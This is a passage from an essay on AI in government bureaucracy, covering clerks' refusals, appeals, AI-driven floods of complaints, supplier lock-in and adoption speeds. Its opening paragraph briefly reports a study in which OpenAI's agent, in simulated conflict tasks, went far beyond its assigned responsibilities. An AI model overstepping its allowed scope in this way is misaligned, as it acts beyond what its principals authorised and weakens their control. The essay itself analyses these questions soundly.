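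Weber's officials have fixed areas of responsibility. This protects the public from officials who exceed their powers, but it may leave nobody responsible for a mistake that falls between two areas. The programmers in the study kept too strictly to their own tasks, while OpenAI's agent went far beyond its own. A general instruction to show more initiative, or less, would therefore correct one fault and worsen the other. Giving one named agent wider authority is a more precise remedy. The evidence for that remedy comes from one company's models in simulated tasks, most of them built to force a conflict, with about 30 runs for each sepsis and news arrangement.

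### Clerks who refuse

A subordinate who can disobey is a risk to superiors but also protects the public from them. A ruler who wants something unlawful done needs many people to carry it out, and any of them can refuse, delay or tell a newspaper.

Suppose that a president wants the tax files of his opponents, that the job takes 100 clerks, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of leaking the order. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI agents do the work and only five people know, the chance is about 77 per cent. Real clerks share the same fears and loyalties, so they do not decide independently, and the order would be more likely to stay secret among the 100 than this calculation suggests, though still much less likely than among the five.

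Officials can check a government by resisting its orders, but this check is unreliable and depends on whom the government appoints. In wartime France, Carmille seems to have obstructed his rulers by working slowly, but the Paris police carried out the arrests they were ordered to make. In the United States, the census director who protected individuals' answers had to retire.

Bullock and colleagues fear a similar loss of restraint on a larger scale. They argue that AI that could match skilled people across a wide range of tasks could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state whose powers of surveillance and control are so great that society can no longer restrain it. One route they describe is automating officials' discretion. They also warn of the opposite outcome, in which private groups with powerful AI make the state irrelevant.

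The objection to relying on officials is that they can obstruct a lawful, elected government just as easily. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) describes how American laws change as they pass down through the layers of an agency. Under one law, government programmers are supposed to choose the security measures that suit their software from a list of about 300. In practice, every official who must approve the software is safer insisting on all 300, which can add months or years to a project and leaves less time to test whether the software is secure.

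Hiring has suffered in the same way. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, and the team that ran it encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer did not recognise the programming languages on his CV as the required experience and rejected him, and he was advised to sell computers in a shop for a few years. He got the job only after senior officials intervened repeatedly. The rules that kept him out descend from a law against patronage, the hiring of friends and supporters.

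These officials were cautious rather than defiant, and Pahlka wants to keep civil servants and have them use more judgement. Her examples still weaken the case for keeping people at every step, because most of the delay she describes protects nobody. A government could let agents handle the routine steps and require a named official to approve any decision that would do serious harm if it were wrong, such as arresting someone or cutting off a family's income. That would keep some of the people who might refuse in the cases where refusal matters most.

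An agent can refuse orders too, because developers train language models to turn down harmful requests. A model might reject an order that frightened clerks would obey. But copies of a model are likely to respond in much the same way, so an office staffed by them would tend to refuse or comply as a whole. Whoever selects and instructs the model would largely make that choice, much as Robodebt's designers made one choice for hundreds of thousands of people.

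### Reasons and appeals

Courts can act without relying on the courage of individual clerks, but only if people learn why a decision went against them and have somewhere to complain. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must give welfare recipients its reasons and a hearing before it stops their payments. The European Union's 2016 data protection law restricted fully automated decisions with legal effects, but it let governments use them if a law authorised them and protected people's rights.

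The 2023 US presidential order on AI, since withdrawn, required agencies to let people appeal against an AI's decision and opt out of its use. Pahlka objected that these requirements would also apply to harmless systems. The post office has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and it is hard to see how anyone could opt out of that. Her objection is convincing for reading addresses, but much less so for deciding benefits, where a mistake can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

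People can rely less on a written reason when a machine can produce a fluent one for any decision. Officials can invent reasons too, but a machine's reasons are easier to test. Suppose a letter refuses a claim because the applicant's savings are above a limit of £16,000. A reviewer can run the case again with only the savings changed, to £10,000. If the machine still refuses, the letter did not give the real reason. A reviewer can't run this test on an official, who remembers the first decision.

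Appeals have a different weakness. They correct mistakes only for people who appeal. If an agent decides 100,000 claims and gets 3 per cent wrong, 3,000 people receive a wrong decision. If one in ten of them appeals and wins, the other 2,700 are left with the wrong decision.

A machine's mistakes often share a cause, however, such as one misread regulation, so a single successful appeal could reveal hundreds of similar mistakes. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt had no such effect, because the department corrected only the debts in those cases. An office that logged every decision could find all the cases an agent had decided the same way, and the law could require the office to reopen them.

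## Where does the comparison with earlier technologies fail?

AI reached officials and the public at about the same time, and the public has often been quicker to use it. By contrast, the households counted in the 1890 census had no tabulating machines of their own. A nurse who gets a letter from the tax office about her rent can now ask a language model to explain it, find the rule behind it and draft her answer.

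Many people already use chatbots to deal with the state. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that about 18.7 per cent of the political conversations in WildChat, a log of chatbot use, concerned government services, compared with 4.8 per cent about elections and voting. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, cites an estimate that 1 per cent of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government, and calculates that this is around 2 billion requests a year.

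### Four thousand pages for a German court

Many public services depend on the effort of contacting them to keep demand down. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) gives the examples of planning objections, letters to elected representatives and requests for official information. Fewer people send these than might, because doing so takes time or expertise. A language model removes most of the sender's work, but an official still has to read and answer each one.

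Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for services that had come under strain in this way. They considered 2,288 services in 12 countries and kept 84 where demand had changed and an official or a credible outsider attributed the change to AI. In 87 per cent of these cases, the cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters to these courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

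The 84 cases do not show how much of each increase AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The method also favours services that accept free text, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a letter but not in a box on a form. When requests to public authorities rose in 2025, Britain's information regulator said in its guidance only that AI "may explain" the rise, according to The MJ, a local government magazine.

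Requests seem to have grown more in length than in number. Schmitz and colleagues classed 90 per cent of their cases as increases in complexity and 60 per cent as increases in volume, and many as both. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Guardian, describes the same pattern in Britain. An organisation of council lawyers reported that most complaints had become ten times as long, and that the longest known one had about 200 pages. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5 per cent above the previous peak.

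Two European Union offices published figures on the value of the additional complaints. The European Ombudsman (2026) investigates complaints about EU institutions, and the European Data Protection Supervisor checks how they handle personal data. Pisonero Hernández gives the Supervisor's figures in *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
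|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the Ombudsman | 2,264 | 3,490 | up 54% |
| Inquiries by the Ombudsman | 415 | 492 | up 19% |
| Complaints to the Data Protection Supervisor | 555 | 2,725 | up 391% |
| Complaints the Supervisor could consider | about 108 | 133 | up 23% |

Both offices blame AI tools for at least part of the rise. The Ombudsman believes that chatbots suggest the office to people who ask for help with the EU. Most of the Supervisor's complaints concerned matters outside its powers. If rejecting such a complaint takes half an hour, the Supervisor's staff spent about 220 hours on rejections in 2024 and 1,300 in 2025, an increase of roughly eight months of one person's work. The office also received 25 more complaints that it could consider, some from people who might otherwise never have written.

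### Ten thousand versions of one comment

American agencies must invite public comments on most new regulations and consider them. Campaigns have long given supporters template letters, and software can group identical copies so that an official reads the text once. AI defeats this method by wording the same point differently for each sender. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) reports that the IRS cannot identify comments written with AI and has no policy on them. One proposed rule on digital assets such as cryptocurrency drew 44,821 comments, and some commenters mentioned using AI.

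Officials told GAO that these comments did not substantially change their timetable, because they had enough staff at the time. The IRS finished that rule in December 2024, before its 2025 staff cuts, so a similar number of comments might cause more trouble now. A bill in the US House of Representatives (2026) would require every agency to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

Agencies can also struggle to tell whether a flood of comments is genuine. In 2025 an air quality agency in Southern California received 20,000 comments against a rule meant to encourage heat pumps. According to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), the agency doubted that they were authentic. An unusual number of comments is a reason to check, but real opponents can also organise quickly.

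Agencies have begun to respond to others' use of AI by using it themselves. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a rule. This works for counting opinions, but agencies must by law weigh arguments. If 9,999 people object to the cost of a rule and one engineer points out that it would make a boiler unsafe, the engineer's comment matters most, and a summary of common themes may omit it.

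Forgery has become easier too. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports data from AppZen, whose software checks employees' expense claims. The AI-made share of the fake receipts it flagged rose from zero in March 2025 to 70.8 per cent in mid-May 2026. But there were only 1,471 AI-made receipts, for about $100 each, and AppZen's co-founder acknowledged in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes remain a tiny share of all receipts.

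These employees were cheating their employers, but a café owner could use the same trick to invent costs on a tax return. Better forgeries will make a tax office easier to fool if it relies on the look of a receipt, but they matter much less if it can compare the receipt with the seller's own record, as China did with its VAT invoices.

### Presses, telegrams and signatures

Governments and their opponents have used the same new tools before. Luther's supporters used the same kind of presses as the sellers of indulgences, and Indian nationalists organised over a telegraph network the British had built.

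Officials could ignore a pamphlet, at some risk, because it was addressed to the public, whereas an office today usually has to respond to a benefit claim, an appeal or an information request. A shopkeeper's telegram to the governor of Ceylon was closer to a modern complaint, but he had to pay to send it. English settlement certificates were closer still, since a parish that accepted one took on a legal duty. Printing made blank forms cheap, but the need for signatures still limited how many people could obtain a certificate.

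Proof of identity could partly replace those signatures. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks so that an office can limit how many requests one person makes. These checks would not shorten a 200-page letter, though a word limit might. Governments have already responded in 56 per cent of the 84 cases, introducing AI tools in 21 and making it harder to apply in 14. Australia, for instance, has considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some comments based on the senders' internet addresses.

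Such measures usually work, and Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far. They worry that fees and appointments can be introduced quickly but deter poor and vulnerable people most, while designing a better service takes years.

Easier complaints also get more wrong decisions corrected, a benefit that workload counts leave out. In the office that makes 3,000 wrong decisions, 300 people get the right decision on appeal if one in ten appeals. If AI led one in three to appeal, 1,000 would. There is no evidence from the German courts that claimants now win more often, but even at an unchanged success rate, more people win when more people make claims.

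### Leaving Hollerith

A handful of companies make the strongest AI models, and governments buy from them. The American census office was in a similar position in 1900, when Herman Hollerith raised the rent on his machines. Within ten years it stopped depending on him by setting up its own workshop and employing an engineer who designed a rival machine.

No government could repeat this so cheaply with a leading language model, because such models are extremely expensive to train, as Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But the census bureau did not match Hollerith's machines at first either, and went back to slower equipment. Similarly, an office that only needs to copy the rent from a tenant's letter could use a smaller model. Farrell and Shalizi expect power to be more concentrated if large models keep a decisive advantage than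 if small, cheap ones can do much of the same work.

Each census also had an end date, so the bureau could publish its tables and then start the next count on different machines. The IRS has never had such a break, which is one reason its master file is still in use after several attempts to replace it. Using AI to read a backlog of old forms is like the census, because the office can change suppliers when the backlog is gone. An AI agent that handles live cases is more like the master file, because new cases keep arriving.

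The more it costs an office to change suppliers, the more its present supplier can charge. Suppose a rival offers the same service for £1 million a year, but moving to it would cost £3 million in new software, testing and training. Spread over five years, the move adds £600,000 a year, so the present supplier can charge up to £1.6 million a year before the office would save money by leaving. If the office kept its own records and test cases, and ran a second model on some of the work, moving would cost less and the supplier could not charge as much.

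American agencies did not protect themselves in this way when they began to rent computing over the internet. Lewis writes that many became tied to a single supplier and that falling costs rarely saved the government money. Much federal computing work is outsourced, so suppliers also tend to define the problem their product will solve.

An AI supplier can affect an office's decisions as well as what it pays. A tabulating machine in the census building counted the same way every day, but a language model often runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change its instructions or replace it with a new version. The same benefit claim might then succeed in February and fail in March, although nobody in the office had changed a rule. An office could detect this by running a fixed set of old cases after every update, if its contract guarantees notice of updates and it still employs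 people who can judge the results.

Unlike other customers, a government can make laws. Congress helped the census office by making it permanent, and a law could restrict what an AI company charges or whom it serves. But no law can quickly restore skills an office has lost.

### Three and a half years

AI has spread unusually fast among the public. Freedman reports that by May 2026, 63 per cent of the British population had used ChatGPT or a competitor. Five years after the public launch of the World Wide Web, only 9 per cent of households had internet access. These figures exaggerate the difference, because someone who tried a chatbot once counts as a user, while a household in the 1990s needed a computer and a connection.

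Governments adopted earlier tools at very different speeds:

| Change | First trial or use | In use for the whole task | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punched cards in the American census | 1889 | 1890 | about 1 year |
| Computer processing of American tax returns | 1962 | 1967 | 5 years |
| Computerised VAT invoices in China | 1994 | 2003 | about 9 years |
| Electronic records for England's family doctors | about 1989 | 2004 | 15 years |
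| Computer decisions on Dutch student grants | mid-1960s | 1986 | about 20 years |

The census was quick because one office did one repetitive job to a deadline. The Dutch grants were slow because officials first had to standardise their judgements, and a new law had to be made to work with the computer. Governments have had four years so far to adopt language models. In the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, most of the tools that governments introduced handle a single step, such as sorting comments. This evidence does not show that AI is moving through government at a speed outside the historical range.

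The public can adopt AI faster than the offices that serve it, which is unusual for an information technology. A claimant can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while the office may need a new contract, a security review and perhaps a change in the law. Freedman reports that complaints to British employment tribunals rose by 39 per cent in the year to March 2026, and that some hearings are now due in 2029. He regards AI as one important cause among others.

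AI is also more general than the earlier tools, since one language model can read, sort, compare, draft and reply. If an office speeds up all of these steps, the bottleneck may move outside the office. For example, a benefit office that decides claims five times as fast could send five times as many disputes to a court with the same number of judges.

### Three forecasts

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for expecting AI's effects to take decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect slow change because organisations must change how they work. The Dutch student grants and David's electric motors fit this well. China's invoice system fits less well, because its second phase reached every transaction between firms in about two years once the government made it compulsory. Robodebt spread faster still. A government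 can move quickly when it controls the records and can shift the work onto other people, but neither condition ensures a good result.

Farrell and Shalizi call AI a social technology, one that reorganises relations between people, as markets and bureaucracies do. These technologies all simplify. A price or a census category leaves out most of what is true about a thing so that strangers can deal with it, and the simplification favours some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, crude grades let the owners of grain elevators mix good grain with bad until the whole batch just qualified for a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it. Governments simplified in the same way when they used a printed settlement certificate that left no room for a family's reasons, and when Robodebt spread wages earned in half a year evenly over 26 fortnights.

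Farrell and Shalizi also argue that better models cannot settle many of an agency's choices, because its goals conflict. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to divide materials between the military and civilians, and no calculation could show how many lorries were worth one tank. This argument would hold even if AI became much more capable, whereas their doubts about how well models reason may soon be out of date. But almost any outcome would fit the argument. Farrell and Shalizi admit that a complex description is more likely to be accurate than a simple one, and often less useful. They tentatively predict that bureaucracies using AI will be "less amenable to control than critics fear and proponents hope". The case of the Ottoman telegraph clerks supports this, while the Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh, which gave the state government more control over its own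 officials, count against it.

Other writers expect AI to transform the state quickly. Farrell and Shalizi report that Samuel Hammond, who wrote with Bullock and Krier about the danger of a despotic state, has also argued for letting "software eat the state". Dean Ball, who later drafted the Trump administration's AI plan, wrote in 2025 that a leader's orders lose something at each level of an organisation, but that millions of AI agents would carry them out at once.

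Ball is right that orders change on the way down, as they did between London and its customs officers in America. But Robodebt carried out its instructions exactly, and those instructions were unlawful. Officials can also stop a new system before it starts, as the Soviet finance minister did with OGAS. The people who must approve a new system often have something to lose, and the forecast of a fast transformation doesn't adequately account for their resistance.

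At least one forecast has already failed. Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to the government's cost-cutting team whether dismissing expert staff would harm national security. The person replied that human-level AI would arrive in 2026, so most of the jobs would have to go anyway. The IRS was still hiring in 2026.

### The technologies nobody remembers

All three forecasts draw on famous precedents, and a technology usually becomes famous because it changed something. Suppose that 100 governments bought a new machine and it transformed 20 of them. If historians wrote about 15 of those 20 and only 5 of the other 80, a reader would find 15 successes in 20 cases and estimate a success rate of 75 per cent, when the true rate was 20 per cent. Studying failures such as OGAS helps, but people tend to remember only the failures that make a good story.

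Researchers are selective in a similar way. Mastrorocco and Teso had a good reason to leave the telegraph out of their published paper, but readers of that paper do not learn that new telegraph stations brought no new federal offices.

Printing, railways and telegraphs, punched cards, and computers also make a very small sample. Even if all four had clearly strengthened governments, that would not show that most information technologies do, because four out of four would happen about one time in twenty even if only 47 per cent did. The four are not independent either, because IBM grew out of Hollerith's punched-card company and early computers took over work that punched cards had organised. Adding typewriters, carbon paper, microfilm, photocopiers and fax machines, which also changed how offices handled information, might give a different average.

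This problem affects comparisons within one technology less. The estimate from the Smartcards study, for example, does not depend on how many technologies there have been. But it shows only what happened when one state introduced one system, not how often governments manage to introduce such systems.

Similar filters already limit the public evidence on AI. According to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), 65 of the 126 AI uses that the IRS listed in June 2025 were either too sensitive for public reporting or research projects exempt from it.
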